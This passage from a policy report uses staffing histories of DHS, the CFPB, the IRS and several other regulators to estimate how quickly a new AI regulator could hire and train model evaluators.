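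GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), the latest edition, summarises how the high-risk listing changed. GAO's older web page, *DHS Management*, adds the 2013 change, and Government Executive's *Homeland Security management still 'high risk', GAO says* (2005) describes an early review.

| Date | Position on the list |
|---|---|
| January 2003 | GAO lists the whole transformation of the department |
| April 2005 | The department is still high risk, with problems in planning, personnel and the monitoring of integration |
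| 2011 | Key security operations are in place, but GAO names five areas to fix: personnel, acquisition, information technology (IT), finance and management functions |
| 2013 | GAO narrows the listing to acquisition, IT, finance and personnel |
| 2023 | GAO narrows it again, to IT and finance |
| February 2025 | Both remain, and the department has achieved seven of the 14 outcomes GAO requires |

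DHS took a little longer to establish its security operations than GAO's estimate of five to seven years. Its management functions took much longer. Acquisition and personnel management stayed on GAO's High-Risk List for 20 years, and IT and financial management were still on it after 22.

Most of the unfinished work is in finance. The department has achieved five of the six IT outcomes but only two of the eight financial ones. Auditors have approved its financial statements every year since fiscal 2013, but they have never given a clean opinion on its internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and unauthorised access. DHS has postponed its target for that opinion to fiscal 2028.

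Incompatible systems are part of the reason. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the component that responds to disasters, uses six separate systems for finance and purchasing. In February 2023, GAO noted that DHS had been trying to modernise its financial systems for decades. The Coast Guard had a new system by then but couldn't declare it fully operational because it hadn't fixed the faults found in testing. It was still working on serious faults two years later.

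Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, testified for GAO that the problems in IT and finance had persisted since the department began. He also reported that DHS had 459 open GAO recommendations. However, DHS had carried out 84 per cent of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70 per cent across the government. By July 2026, GAO considered 39 of the open recommendations a priority, and IT and cybersecurity were among the three areas it highlighted, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

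The length of the listing probably overstates how long the merger itself took. Some components had problems before they joined DHS. The Immigration and Naturalization Service had unreliable addresses for the people it was supposed to track, and the Coast Guard was about to replace much of its fleet. FEMA's six systems all belong to one component, so combining 22 bodies doesn't fully explain them. GAO also keeps an area on the list until it has seen enough progress, even if the agency's leaders are committed and have a good plan. In 2025, DHS fully met three of GAO's five criteria and partially met the other two, capacity and demonstrated progress.

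### Morale and its causes

DHS employees have been less satisfied than other federal staff since the first surveys. The 2004 figures below come from Nextgov's *The Rx for DHS' low employee morale* (2012) and the rest from GAO's 2012 audit. The 2004 figures may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, because the index GAO used for those starts in 2006.

| Year | DHS staff satisfied | Government-wide | Gap in points |
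|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 56% | 68% | 12 |
| 2006 | 59% | 66% | 7 |
| 2008 | 63% | 67% | 4 |
| 2010 | 65% | 69% | 4 |
| 2011 | 64% | 68% | 4 |

The gap narrowed only in the department's first five years. Surveys also measure engagement, meaning how absorbed people are in their work and how much extra effort they put in. DHS's engagement score fell for five years before rising in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 it was still the lowest of 20 large and very large agencies.

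These averages can't show whether the merger lowered morale, since staff in some components may have been unhappy anyway. GAO's *DHS Employee Morale*, the statistical appendix to the 2012 audit, helps separate these two explanations. In 2011 the department scored 60.1 for engagement, 7 points below the rest of the government. Differences in age, sex, race, seniority, location and length of service didn't explain the gap.

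TSA accounts for more than a third of the 7-point gap between DHS and other agencies. Its airport screeners scored only 50.9, and the rest of DHS was 4.4 points behind other agencies. TSA already existed when the department was founded, and a screeners' union representative blamed a yearly test that could make good screeners lose their jobs, a complaint that has little to do with the merger.

GAO also compared components that existed before the department with those it classed as created alongside it. The older group, made up of the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center, scored 69.3. The newer group scored 59.2, and the rest of the government scored 67.1. This suggests that an agency can join a large department without lasting damage to morale, at least if it stays intact. Coast Guard officials credited a strong sense of mission and team spirit, so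 old loyalties may have helped, although the survey covered only the Coast Guard's civilian staff.

GAO's grouping is also crude, because GAO put FEMA in the newer group although FEMA had existed for more than 20 years before the merger. FEMA scored 58.0, so long experience as a separate agency didn't guarantee good morale.

The border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), offers a closer comparison. In September 2003 it announced a plan to replace separate customs, immigration and agriculture inspectors with general officers, who would look for terrorists and do the traditional customs and immigration checks, and agricultural specialists. In focus groups in 2007, staff who weren't supervisors complained about the change. In 2011, CBP's field operations staff, who work at the ports of entry, scored 57.5 for engagement, while the Border Patrol, which remained a distinct force within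 CBP, scored 69.2.

Combining jobs may therefore harm morale more than moving a unit into a new department does. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a union representative for the field operations staff blamed low morale on staff shortages, temporary postings to the south-west border and managers' resistance to remote work. A survey of the same units before and after the merger would be a better test.

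Several headquarters offices that had no existing unit to build on had particularly low scores. The department's intelligence office scored 53.2, the lowest of any component, and its science office scored 55.7. The intelligence score comes from only 150 respondents and has a margin of error of 4 points, but even the top of that range is far below the government average. Staff in the management directorate and the Secretary's office were also less engaged than comparable employees elsewhere. The inspector general's office was an exception among the new offices, with a score of 70.5.

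The morale gap between DHS staff and their counterparts at other agencies was widest, at almost 10 points, among people with six to ten years in their component, many of whom had joined around the time of the merger. It was about 4 points for those with 11 to 20 years and 7 points for those with more than 20. This suggests that loyalty to former agencies wasn't the main cause of low morale, since that should have made the gap widest among the longest-serving staff. Screeners from TSA's first hiring wave probably widened the gap in the six-to-ten-year group. People in their first year were about as engaged as new staff at other agencies, which suggests that DHS didn't recruit unusually discontented people.

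### Size or breadth of mission

DHS was both very large and unusually varied, and either could explain its slow integration. The Defense Department's history shows that a shared mission is not enough to make a very large merger quick. Nearly all of its founding agencies worked on national defence, and in 2003 GAO thought DHS's variety might make it even harder to build than the Defense Department. But the older department also took many years to integrate, and in 2025 it was the only major federal agency that had never received a clean audit opinion on its financial statements. DHS received its first after about ten years.

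The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was a much smaller merger, with thousands of staff rather than tens of thousands. President Nixon created it in 1970 by merging pollution programmes from several departments. Kelly's detailed cases include both EPA and DHS. He concluded that larger agencies are harder to establish and can cause confusion if their scope is unclear, while smaller ones tend to have more specific mandates.

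But EPA differed from DHS in both size and breadth, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. GAO's list also can't show when EPA finished integrating, because GAO started the list in 1990, when EPA was already 20 years old. The 2025 list includes EPA for how it assesses and manages chemical risks. GAO reported that poor workforce planning was making it harder for EPA to recruit and keep the staff this work needs, such as toxicologists and biologists, so an agency can evidently overcome the problems of a merger and still lack specialists decades later.

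The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is far smaller than DHS, yet the 2011 review found that its founders also neglected management.

Size and breadth probably caused different problems at DHS. A large department has more accounts to combine and more computer systems to replace, which would explain why finance took longest. Breadth makes it harder to agree on priorities or to design a common job, as CBP tried to do for its inspectors. This explanation is plausible but rests on few cases. If it is right, a small, narrow regulator could integrate its staff much faster than DHS did.

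### What transferred staff bring with them

The main advantage of a transfer is that people can keep doing work they already know. DHS didn't have to teach the Coast Guard to run rescues or the Secret Service to protect the President. The advantage shrinks when the new agency gives transferred staff different work, because their old agency chose and trained them for their previous jobs. A customs inspector knows how to examine goods but may have to learn how to question a traveller about a visa.

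The growth formula's assumptions give a rough estimate of the capacity lost to retraining. Suppose an AI regulator receives 300 people on its first day, of whom 200 can carry on with their old work and 100 need retraining. If each of those 100 does 40 per cent of a trained person's work in the first year and takes up a quarter of a trained colleague's time, the regulator's effective capacity is 200 + 40 − 25 = 215 trained people. That is far more than it could have hired and trained in a year, but about 28 per cent less than its headcount.

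Even this assumes that the 200 can teach what the others need to learn, which is unlikely if the others will be evaluating frontier models. If the regulator also inherited a small team of government evaluators, it should keep that team together at first, as DHS did with the Coast Guard. Spreading the evaluators across new departments would give every manager a little expertise but could leave no group able to complete an evaluation.

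## Building an expert regulator: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and comparable bodies

While DHS absorbed whole agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) chose individual staff from older regulators and hired the rest. The bureau protects the customers of banks and other lenders by writing rules, handling complaints and sending examiners to check whether companies obey the law. An examiner has to understand both consumer law and a bank's records, so the job is closer to evaluating AI models than airport screening is. The main difference is the supply of experienced staff, because the United States already had thousands of experienced bank examiners when the bureau opened.

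Congress created the bureau on 21 July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau opened exactly a year later, when it took over powers from seven other agencies.

### Growth by year

The 2010 to 2014 headcounts below come from the CFPB's *Financial Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2014), and the last comes from FinTech Futures' *CFPB Staffing, Fines up in Fiscal 2015* (2015). US fiscal years end on 30 September.

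| End of fiscal year | Staff | Net gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58 | – | – |
| 2011 | 663 | 605 | 1,043% |
| 2012 | 970 | 307 | 46% |
| 2013 | 1,335 | 365 | 38% |
| 2014 | 1,443 | 108 | 8% |
| 2015 | 1,529 | 86 | 6% |

The first year's percentage mostly reflects the bureau's tiny starting size, so the net gains are more informative. According to the CFPB's *Growing our Human Capital* (2012), 232 of the staff who joined in fiscal 2011 transferred from other agencies. Excluding these transfers, the bureau's net gain was 373 people that year, 307 in 2012 and 365 in 2013. It added roughly the same number each year while its staff doubled, so its growth rate fell.

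Under Penrose's theory, hiring can rise as earlier recruits become able to train new ones, but the bureau's hiring didn't rise. The headcounts can't show whether managers' time, the personnel office or the supply of good applicants limited it.

Growth then slowed abruptly. The bureau had 1,226 employees on 30 June 2013, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Bureau is Significantly Under Budget Thru 3Q FY 2013* (2013). It added 109 in the next three months, but only 108 in the whole of the following year. Yet at the end of that year, fiscal 2014, the bureau said it still had fewer staff than its duties required.

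These figures give a rough idea of *k*, the number of newcomers trained per remaining employee. Assuming that 10 per cent of staff left each year, the bureau took in about 0.63 newcomers for each person who stayed when it grew by 46 per cent, and about 0.53 when it grew by 38 per cent. The number it fully trained was probably lower, because some of those on the payroll in September had only just arrived.

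### Why the counts differ

Official reports differ on how many people worked at the bureau when it opened in July 2011. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Further Enhance Internal Controls for Certain Hiring Processes* (2015), an audit by the bureau's inspector general, gives 212 employees, while the CFPB's *Developing our human capital* (2011) gives almost 500.

The inspector general mentions the 232 transferred staff separately, so the count of 212 probably excludes them, and including them brings the total to 444. The bureau may also have counted people who had accepted jobs but not yet started, since its transfers continued until October. If its figure is right, the bureau gained about 160 more people in the ten weeks before the fiscal year ended.

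The CFPB's *FY 2013 Budget Justification* gives a still lower figure for fiscal 2011, 178 FTEs. Most of the 663 employees had worked for only a few months of that year. If staff numbers had risen evenly from 58 to 663, the average would have been about 360, twice the FTE figure. The year-end headcount therefore greatly overstates how much work the bureau could do that year.

The 2014 figures have a smaller discrepancy. The inspector general counted 1,428 employees in December, 15 fewer than the bureau reported for September. The bureau may have lost a few people that autumn, or the two counts may have used slightly different definitions.

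### A year of preparation

The bureau spent its first year inside the Treasury, which gave it more time to prepare than the 60 days DHS had. Planning began before the law passed, according to the Federal Reserve and Treasury OIGs' *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011). The Treasury commissioned a study of earlier mergers and new agencies in May 2010, and by July its officials had a plan for setting up the bureau.

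The bureau spent much of that year setting up the means to hire. It built up a personnel team in October 2010, chose its payroll and personnel systems in December and had them working in February 2011, when it also gained the authority to employ people itself. That month 95 new employees took the federal oath together, according to Government Executive's *Starting From Square One*. Until then the bureau had depended heavily on staff borrowed from other agencies. The CFPB's *CFO update for the second quarter of fiscal year 2011* (2011) lists these staff, and services from other agencies, as its largest expenditures.

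The bureau also used other agencies' systems. A Treasury service centre advertised its vacancies, rated applications and listed qualified candidates. The Treasury handled the bureau's accounts and supplied much of its computer infrastructure. The bureau planned to keep records for its first examinations in a system from the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator that was about to close. An AI regulator could use other agencies' payroll and recruitment services in the same way, but it would probably have to build its own secure systems for testing models.

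### Choosing transferred staff

The law allowed the bureau to take certain employees from other agencies, but Dennis Slagter, its personnel chief, told Government Executive that the bureau asked for volunteers instead. More than 1,300 people expressed interest. By the end of June 2011 the bureau had made 349 offers, and 172 people had accepted.

This probably avoided some of the resentment that can follow a compulsory merger, and it let the bureau pick people who suited the work. But the bureau had to negotiate separate agreements with six agencies, which took time. ASR Analytics' *Independent Performance Audit of CFPB Operations and Budget* (2011) describes these negotiations as lengthy but worthwhile.

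The bureau relied on other federal employers for more of its staff than the number of formal transfers suggests. A year after it opened, about 26 per cent of its staff had come from the Federal Reserve or other financial regulators, 33 per cent from elsewhere in the federal government, 2 per cent from state or local government and 39 per cent from outside government. Many recruits therefore already knew how a federal agency works, even if they had to learn the bureau's rules.

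An AI regulator couldn't hire a quarter of its staff from other regulators of frontier AI. If it had to train its own evaluators, it would grow more slowly than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did, even with as many managers.

### Money and hiring rules

The bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of annual appropriations by Congress. The bureau asks for what it needs, up to a cap. For fiscal 2011, Dodd-Frank set the cap at 10 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, rising to 12 per cent by 2013. The bureau could therefore draw money as soon as it was ready to spend it. The CFPB's *CFO update for the third quarter of fiscal year 2011* (2011) lists four requests before the bureau opened, from $18.4 million in August 2010 to $74.5 million in June 2011, totalling about $135 million.

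The bureau's funding cap did not limit its growth. The bureau requested $162 million of a possible $498 million in fiscal 2011 and $343 million of $548 million in 2012. In 2014, when hiring had slowed, it still requested $74 million less than the cap allowed.

Dodd-Frank also let the bureau waive many federal hiring rules until July 2015. It could fill posts outside the competitive service as long as the process was fair and open and kept the preference for military veterans. But it had no direct-hire authority, and it chose to keep parts of the ordinary process, such as ranking applicants by their skills, so the waiver may have saved less time than it could have. The bureau also paid salaries comparable to the Federal Reserve's, which made it more attractive to applicants than most agencies.

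About a fifth of employees volunteered as recruiters, sharing vacancies with their professional contacts. An AI regulator could copy this inexpensive way to reach specialists, but it takes time from staff who may also be training new hires.

### Planned and actual staff

Despite these advantages, the bureau grew more slowly than it had planned. The table compares its plans, including those in DSNews' *CFPB to Grow Staff Over Next Two Years to Meet Goals*, with its actual staffing. For plans given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), the actual figure is the average of the headcounts at the start and end of the year. The 2014 plan is probably also in FTEs.

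| Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 1,200 staff by the end of 2012 | 1,014 in November 2012, and 1,226 in June 2013 |
| 942 FTEs in fiscal 2012 | Average headcount of about 820 |
| 1,359 FTEs in fiscal 2013, or 1,214 in a later plan | Average headcount of about 1,150 |
| 1,545 in fiscal 2014 | Average headcount of about 1,390 |
| As many as 1,700 eventually | 1,529 in September 2015 |

The bureau reached its target of 1,200 staff about six months late, and its average staff in each year was between 5 and 15 per cent below plan. These are modest shortfalls for a new agency. Just over two years after opening, it had the 1,325 people called for in its first organisational design, but by then it wanted more.

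The bureau missed its target for the end of 2012 even though it had a year to prepare, ample money and a large pool of trained examiners. An AI regulator could also fall behind schedule, and a similar six-month delay would use up half of a one-year slowdown.

### Output beside headcount

The bureau started work well before it was fully staffed. It took complaints about credit cards from its opening day, and that month it issued interim rules for its investigations and hearings. The bureau reported that it had begun examining the country's largest banks within its first six months, before the end of January 2012 (CFPB, 2012). Its transferred examiners already knew how to examine a bank, and it had nearly finished a handbook of procedures before it opened.

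The lack of a director, as well as staff numbers, limited the bureau's early work. Until it had a director, it couldn't use some of its new powers, such as supervising many lenders that weren't banks. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray on 4 January 2012, more than five months after the bureau opened, without waiting for the Senate to confirm him. A legislature that gives an AI regulator new powers should therefore avoid making them depend on a single appointment, or the regulator may hire inspectors before it has the legal authority to use them.

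The bureau issued its largest early rules, new standards for mortgage lending, in fiscal 2013. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2013), which includes the bureau's own performance figures, shows that the bureau finished 78 per cent of its proposed rules that year within nine months of the end of public comment, down from 100 per cent the year before. In fiscal 2014 it again finished all of them on time. The dip may reflect the difficulty of the mortgage rules, and a few late rules can change the percentage a lot.

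Complaints to the bureau grew much faster than its staff. FinTech Futures' *CFPB Expands Employees, Budget in FY 2014* (2014) reports that complaints rose from 144,000 in fiscal 2013 to 240,600 in fiscal 2014. The complaints office had about 11 per cent of the bureau's positions in both years, so its staff probably grew by less than a tenth. Its employees may have become more productive with experience, as the growth model predicts. But companies answer many of the complaints, and the totals don't show how well the bureau handled them.

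Money recovered for consumers is an even less reliable measure, because it can depend on a few large cases and doesn't count careful examinations that find nothing wrong. Enforcement actions secured $394 million from credit card companies in fiscal 2013. The following year's total for relief and penalties was almost $4 billion, but $2.6 billion of it came from cases against two mortgage servicers.

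### Managers and training

Managers were harder to find than staff. The bureau had filled 19 of 35 assistant director posts by June 2011 and 20 of 36 by October, although more than 200 transferred staff joined over roughly the same period. Two of the six posts above assistant director were also empty. If Penrose is right, these vacancies were probably more serious than the 400 or so other important vacancies, because assistant directors defined the skills the bureau needed in its specialists.

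In the October 2011 audit, the consulting firm ASR Analytics rated the bureau on 102 points. It gave 67 of them green, its best rating, and none red. Communications received 47 green ratings out of 58, but personnel management received only five out of 13 and complaint handling six out of 18. The bureau had chosen the five areas for review, and they didn't include bank examinations, so the audit couldn't show how good the bureau's examiners were.

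New examiners and complaints staff had received about three weeks of core training, and the bureau had no complete training plan. Fourteen months later, it described its early courses as "just-in-time" and had only begun the detailed analysis of an examiner's job it needed for a full programme. Experienced bank examiners could probably manage with this, but recruits from outside the field would have depended much more on colleagues.

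### Controls, offices and fairness

The inspector general's 2015 hiring audit found incomplete records. Of 20 vacancies advertised between July 2012 and February 2013, 18 had a job analysis, which determines how the agency judges applicants, but no evidence that the hiring manager had approved it. The form had no line for the manager's signature, so some managers may have approved the analysis without leaving a record. All five signing bonuses in the auditors' sample lacked the required forms, although a senior official had approved each one.

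The bureau didn't properly measure how long hiring took. It told senior managers how long was spent choosing from a list of qualified candidates, but by the end of 2014 it still wasn't comparing the other main steps with target dates, so it couldn't easily tell which step was slowing its growth. The audit didn't examine whether the people the bureau hired were good at their jobs.

GAO gave the bureau a clean opinion on its financial statements from the first year, while DHS took about ten years to get one. But DHS had to combine the accounts of 22 agencies, which is much harder than starting new accounts for one bureau. In 2013 GAO noted weaknesses in how the bureau recorded unpaid bills, and in 2014 it classed them as a material weakness, its most serious category. The problem worsened after hiring had slowed, so rapid growth may not have been the main cause.

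Office space took years to arrange. In September 2014, the Washington headquarters still occupied space borrowed through four other agencies. The regional examiners mostly travelled and needed little office space, which made fast growth easier.

Separate reviews in 2014 found weaknesses closer to the bureau's main work. The inspector general reported in March that the bureau was issuing too many examination reports late. Such delays matter because a company may leave a fault uncorrected until it receives the findings. Auditors also found gaps in the bureau's written procedures for protecting the consumer data it collected.

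In 2014 the bureau also abandoned its system for rating staff, after an analysis showed that white employees had received higher ratings on average than Black and Hispanic employees. It compensated many of the employees who had received lower ratings. A difference in ratings doesn't by itself prove discrimination, but the dispute led to congressional hearings and took up managers' time. By then the employees had voted to join a union. A young agency could face the same problem if it hires hundreds of people before it has tested how it will rate them.

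### Audit inspectors after Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board resembles the consumer bureau in several ways. Congress created it in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for it, and its staff aren't federal employees, so it could recruit experienced auditors without the civil service process.

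The board had somewhat more than 100 staff at the end of 2003 and roughly twice as many a year later. Its growth then slowed to a little under 20 per cent a year, bringing it to around 500 staff by 2008. It began in 2003 with limited inspections of the four largest audit firms and started its full inspection programme the next year. An AI regulator could also begin with limited inspections of a few laboratories, so that its first evaluators could learn from real cases before they had to teach many recruits.

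### Nuclear engineers for reactors that were mostly never built

By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, was already 30 years old when it expanded. Congress had offered the industry incentives in 2005, and the commission expected a wave of applications for new reactors. Its staff grew from about 3,100 in 2005 to about 3,800 in 2009, or roughly 5 per cent a year. It had to hire about two people to increase its staff by one, because many of its engineers were retiring.

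Even so, the commission had about eight existing employees for every newcomer in a typical year, compared with about two at the consumer bureau in fiscal 2012. It could therefore give recruits much more individual teaching. It still ran out of room at its Maryland headquarters and rented offices nearby.

By 2009, companies had applied to build 28 reactors, but they later suspended or withdrew most of the plans, and only two of the reactors have been completed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had managed its growth reasonably well but had relied on a poor forecast of its workload. An AI regulator could also overestimate its workload if the number of frontier developers falls or automated tests replace some human evaluation.

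### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

Britain's Building Safety Regulator had to approve work before it had enough specialists. Parliament created it in 2022 in response to the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. Since October 2023 it has controlled the construction of high-rise homes in England, and developers need its approval before they can start building.

The regulator was supposed to decide applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but by 2025 it often took more than six months. For each application it had to assemble a team of building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers, all of whom were scarce. The regulator also blamed incomplete applications, so more staff alone wouldn't have removed the delays. In June 2025 the government announced new leaders, a faster process and more than 100 extra staff, and in January 2026 it moved the regulator out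 of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency.

When the consumer bureau is short of examiners, it can examine fewer banks, and the public may not notice. A shortage of specialists is more obvious at a regulator that must approve each project, because projects are delayed and companies complain. The same would be true of an AI regulator that had to approve every frontier model before release. The delays could help it get more money, but would also put pressure on it to approve models before its evaluators had finished testing them.

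## The tax service's expansion after 2022: generalists and specialists in one agency

After 2022 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the long-established agency that collects US federal taxes, recruited thousands of telephone staff and thousands of scarce tax examiners. It hired both under the same rules and through the same personnel office, so the two kinds of job can be compared directly. For a time, money wasn't the main limit on hiring. In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years on top of its annual budget, including $45.6 billion for enforcement.

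Before the expansion, IRS enforcement staff had fallen from about 50,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in fiscal 2010 to 35,000 in 2021, according to *Planning Efforts to Hire Employees Who Conduct Audits of High Earners* (2023), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The decline left fewer experienced people to teach recruits.

Only part of the new money was available for growth. Congress took back $21.6 billion of it by March 2024. According to TIGTA's *Quarterly Snapshot* (2024), nearly $2 billion of the $3.5 billion the IRS spent from the act in fiscal 2023 covered shortfalls in its ordinary budget. But a lack of money does not explain the agency's early trouble hiring examiners, because it had not spent its whole enforcement budget for fiscal 2022.

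### Hires and net growth

The staff numbers below come from Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Hiring* (2024), a report by the independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers.

| End of fiscal year | Staff | Net gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80,411 | – | – |
| 2022 | 84,553 | 4,142 | 5% |
| 2023 | 89,767 | 5,214 | 6% |
| 2024 | 100,433 | 10,666 | 12% |

The IRS still had more than 100,000 employees in January 2025, according to Federal News Network's *IRS workforce surpasses 100,000 employees, but faces ‘war of attrition’ retaining staff* (2025). It had wanted 106,491 by September 2024 and fell about 6,000 short. In its April 2023 plan, the IRS expected the act to add about 20,000 employees by the same date, and it had gained nearly 16,000 in two years.

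TIGTA's *Communication Breakdowns, Hiring Volume Surges, and Aging System Integration Challenges* (2024) counted 52,789 hires in fiscal 2022 and 2023, when the tax service's workforce grew by only 9,356. About 41 per cent of the hires were internal, and most of the rest replaced people who had left. These figures imply about 10,800 departures a year, which is consistent with Government Executive's (2023) count of more than 43,000 over the four years to fiscal 2022.

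The claim that the act would pay for "87,000 new agents" also confused hires with growth. The number came from a May 2021 Treasury paper, *The American Families Plan Tax Compliance Agenda*, which estimated that about $80 billion would let the IRS hire 86,852 full-time staff by 2031. The estimate covered every kind of employee, including telephone and computer staff.

As FEDweek pointed out, most of the expected hiring would only replace employees who left. The Washington Times (2022) reported an estimate that 52,000 of the IRS's 83,000 employees would retire or resign within six years. At that rate, the agency would need about 87,000 hires in ten years to stay the same size.

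### Telephone staff came first

In 2022, the IRS left 85 per cent of calls unanswered, according to The Washington Times (2023), and had a large backlog of tax returns. That February, OPM gave it direct-hire authority for 10,000 people to process returns and handle taxpayers' accounts. After the act passed, the Treasury promised 5,000 more telephone staff in time for the 2023 filing season, and the IRS announced that it had hired them.

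The number of customer service representatives, who answer most of the calls, rose 12 per cent, from 17,395 in October 2022 to 19,460 a year later. But 24 per cent of them, or about 4,200 people, left during that year. The IRS therefore had to hire about 6,300 people, three for every one it added to the total. Turnover fell to 19 per cent in fiscal 2024, but the IRS still had to replace about 3,700 people. By November 2024 the whole taxpayer services division was barely larger than it had been 13 months earlier.

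### Why the hiring of examiners stalled

Revenue agents examine the more complicated tax returns, such as those of companies and wealthy people. Most work in two divisions, one for large businesses and one for small businesses and the self-employed. The two divisions planned to hire 3,833 agents in fiscal 2023. Halfway through the year they had hired 34 and lost 302, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Leverage the Most Effective Training for Revenue Agents* (2023).

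The surge in hiring for telephone and processing jobs was partly responsible for the delay in enforcement hiring, because it occupied the personnel office. The two enforcement divisions were authorised to hire about 2,750 more employees. Between March and September 2022, the office posted 448 announcements for enforcement jobs and held 219 recruiting events, but only 95 people had started work by the end of that period. An AI regulator that tried to fill its easiest posts first could delay the hiring of its evaluators in the same way, unless it assigned separate recruiters to find them.

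The IRS then had to stop hiring revenue agents because OPM had found that it didn't follow its own policy when it promoted people without competition. In August 2022 the Treasury told the IRS to pause hiring in the lower grades, and in November it extended the pause to all revenue agents. Hiring resumed in stages from January, but one of the senior grades was still on hold in May. The 34 hires are therefore poor evidence of a shortage of accountants.

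Direct-hire authority saved less time as the IRS used it more. In fiscal 2022, hiring an outside recruit this way took an average of 63 days, compared with 111 under the ordinary process. The next year, the number of direct hires more than doubled to about 13,000 and their average hiring time rose to 82 days, while the average under the ordinary process fell to 95. By fiscal 2024 the averages were 88 and 93 days, so the advantage had shrunk from 48 days to five.

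TIGTA's auditors examined a sample of slow hires and found overworked personnel specialists, late security checks and an awkward computer system. Some specialists also couldn't tell which applicants qualified for technical posts, so managers sent back their lists of candidates. In the ordinary hiring process, reviewing outside applications took an average of 44 days instead of the intended 15. The authority had removed some of the legal steps in hiring, but staff still had to complete the others.

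### The recovery in fiscal 2024

The number of revenue agents grew quickly once the pauses ended. This table is based on monthly counts from TIGTA's *High-Income Individual Examinations Increased in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The goals are for September 2024.

| Division | September 2023 | September 2024 | Original goal | Revised goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large business | 2,855 | 4,315 | 4,247 | 4,224 |
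| Small business | 4,177 | 5,096 | 6,559 | 5,378 |
| Both | 7,032 | 9,411 | 10,806 | 9,602 |

Together the divisions grew by 34 per cent in a year, which was 63 per cent of the increase they had originally planned. The IRS lowered the goals in July 2024, after checking how many applicants were likely to arrive in time.

Counts of gross hires conflict. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports 6,144 revenue agents hired by early September, against a goal of 5,155. TIGTA reports only 4,048 hires for the whole year, even though its count includes revenue officers, who collect unpaid tax. If all 6,144 had come from outside and joined these two divisions, about 3,800 agents, more than half the starting number, must have left them. But only about 11 per cent of revenue agents left in fiscal 2022, and at that rate the two divisions would have needed about 3,150 arrivals to grow as they did. The higher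 count therefore probably includes people who changed jobs within the IRS.

The large-business division met its goal, while the small-business division missed even the lower goal. One reason is that 243 agents had left the small-business division for other parts of the IRS by April 2024. Another may be that the two divisions wanted recruits at different levels. In fiscal 2021 and 2022, 78 per cent of the large-business division's new agents joined at senior grades, compared with 10 per cent in the small-business division.

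Senior recruits also finished their initial training sooner. By March 2023, 80 of the 114 agents who had joined the large-business division in fiscal 2022 had completed it, compared with 59 of 460 in the small-business division. But the senior recruits' course was shorter, and TIGTA criticised it for assuming that they already understood individual tax returns. Three of the five recent recruits it interviewed said training on individual returns would have been useful.

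The IRS also had too few applicants. *Applications for revenue-generating IRS jobs are ‘far below’ agency goals* (Government Executive, March 2024) described this as a major obstacle. The Taxpayer Advocate Service blamed a shrinking supply of accounting graduates and vague advertising, such as a single notice for 3,772 revenue agent posts in 252 places.

Pay made the most qualified people even harder to hire. In 2022, federal employees with bachelor's degrees earned 10 per cent less than similar private-sector workers, while those with doctorates or professional degrees earned 29 per cent less. Some financial regulators can also pay more than the IRS. The IRS had so few economists that it refused more than half of its examiners' requests for help from them.

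### What teaching cost

The IRS has measured how much teaching its examiners need, which few agencies seem to have done. A new agent in the small-business division takes two to three years to train and works on 40 practice returns. Teaching 100 recruits takes 18 experienced agents full-time for the first two years. Each recruit thus takes 18 per cent of an experienced agent's time, which is a little less than the quarter assumed in the earlier examples but lasts twice as long. If both divisions had made the 3,833 hires planned for fiscal 2023 and needed teachers at this rate, about 690 agents, roughly a tenth of all they had, would have had to stop working on their own cases to teach.

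An earlier expansion shows how much revenue can be lost when experienced staff train new hires. The IRS hired about 7,300 revenue agents between July 1986 and September 1988 and gave them 61 weeks of instruction over 26 months. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) studied 1,100 of them in five districts and estimated that their instructors would otherwise have brought in about $840 million through audits, a total likely to reach $980 million. Extending the higher figure to all 7,300 agents gives the $6.5 billion loss reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Using IRS Auditors to Train Lost $6.5 Billion, GAO Says*. The IRS put the loss at about half of GAO's estimate, which would still be more than $400,000 per trainee.

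The effect of teaching duties on casework is harder to isolate after 2022. Revenue agents in the small-business division planned to start 10,591 audits of individuals in fiscal 2023, down from 23,672 the year before. The IRS said that moving experienced examiners to teaching had reduced its audit work, but the division was also shifting time to partnerships and similar businesses and losing agents. The large-business division planned 8 per cent fewer examination hours and had no record of how many agents would teach.

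The teaching figure allows a rough estimate of the agents' effective capacity in September 2024. Suppose 11 per cent of the original 7,032 had left, and each of the 3,150 newcomers did a quarter of a trained agent's work. Teaching each newcomer also took 18 per cent of a trained agent's time, so the two divisions could do the work of about 6,500 trained agents. This was 8 per cent less than a year earlier, even though headcount had risen by 34 per cent. The estimate is probably too low for the large-business division, since its senior recruits would have needed less help.

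### The two groups compared

The best comparison uses each group's main year of growth. Arrivals and departures are calculated from net growth and turnover, using the 2022 turnover rate for the agents.

| | Customer service representatives, fiscal 2023 | Revenue agents, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 17,395 | 7,032 |
| Departures | about 4,200 | about 770 |
| Arrivals | about 6,300 | about 3,150 |
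| Net growth | 12% | 34% |
| Arrivals for each person who stayed | 0.47 | 0.50 |
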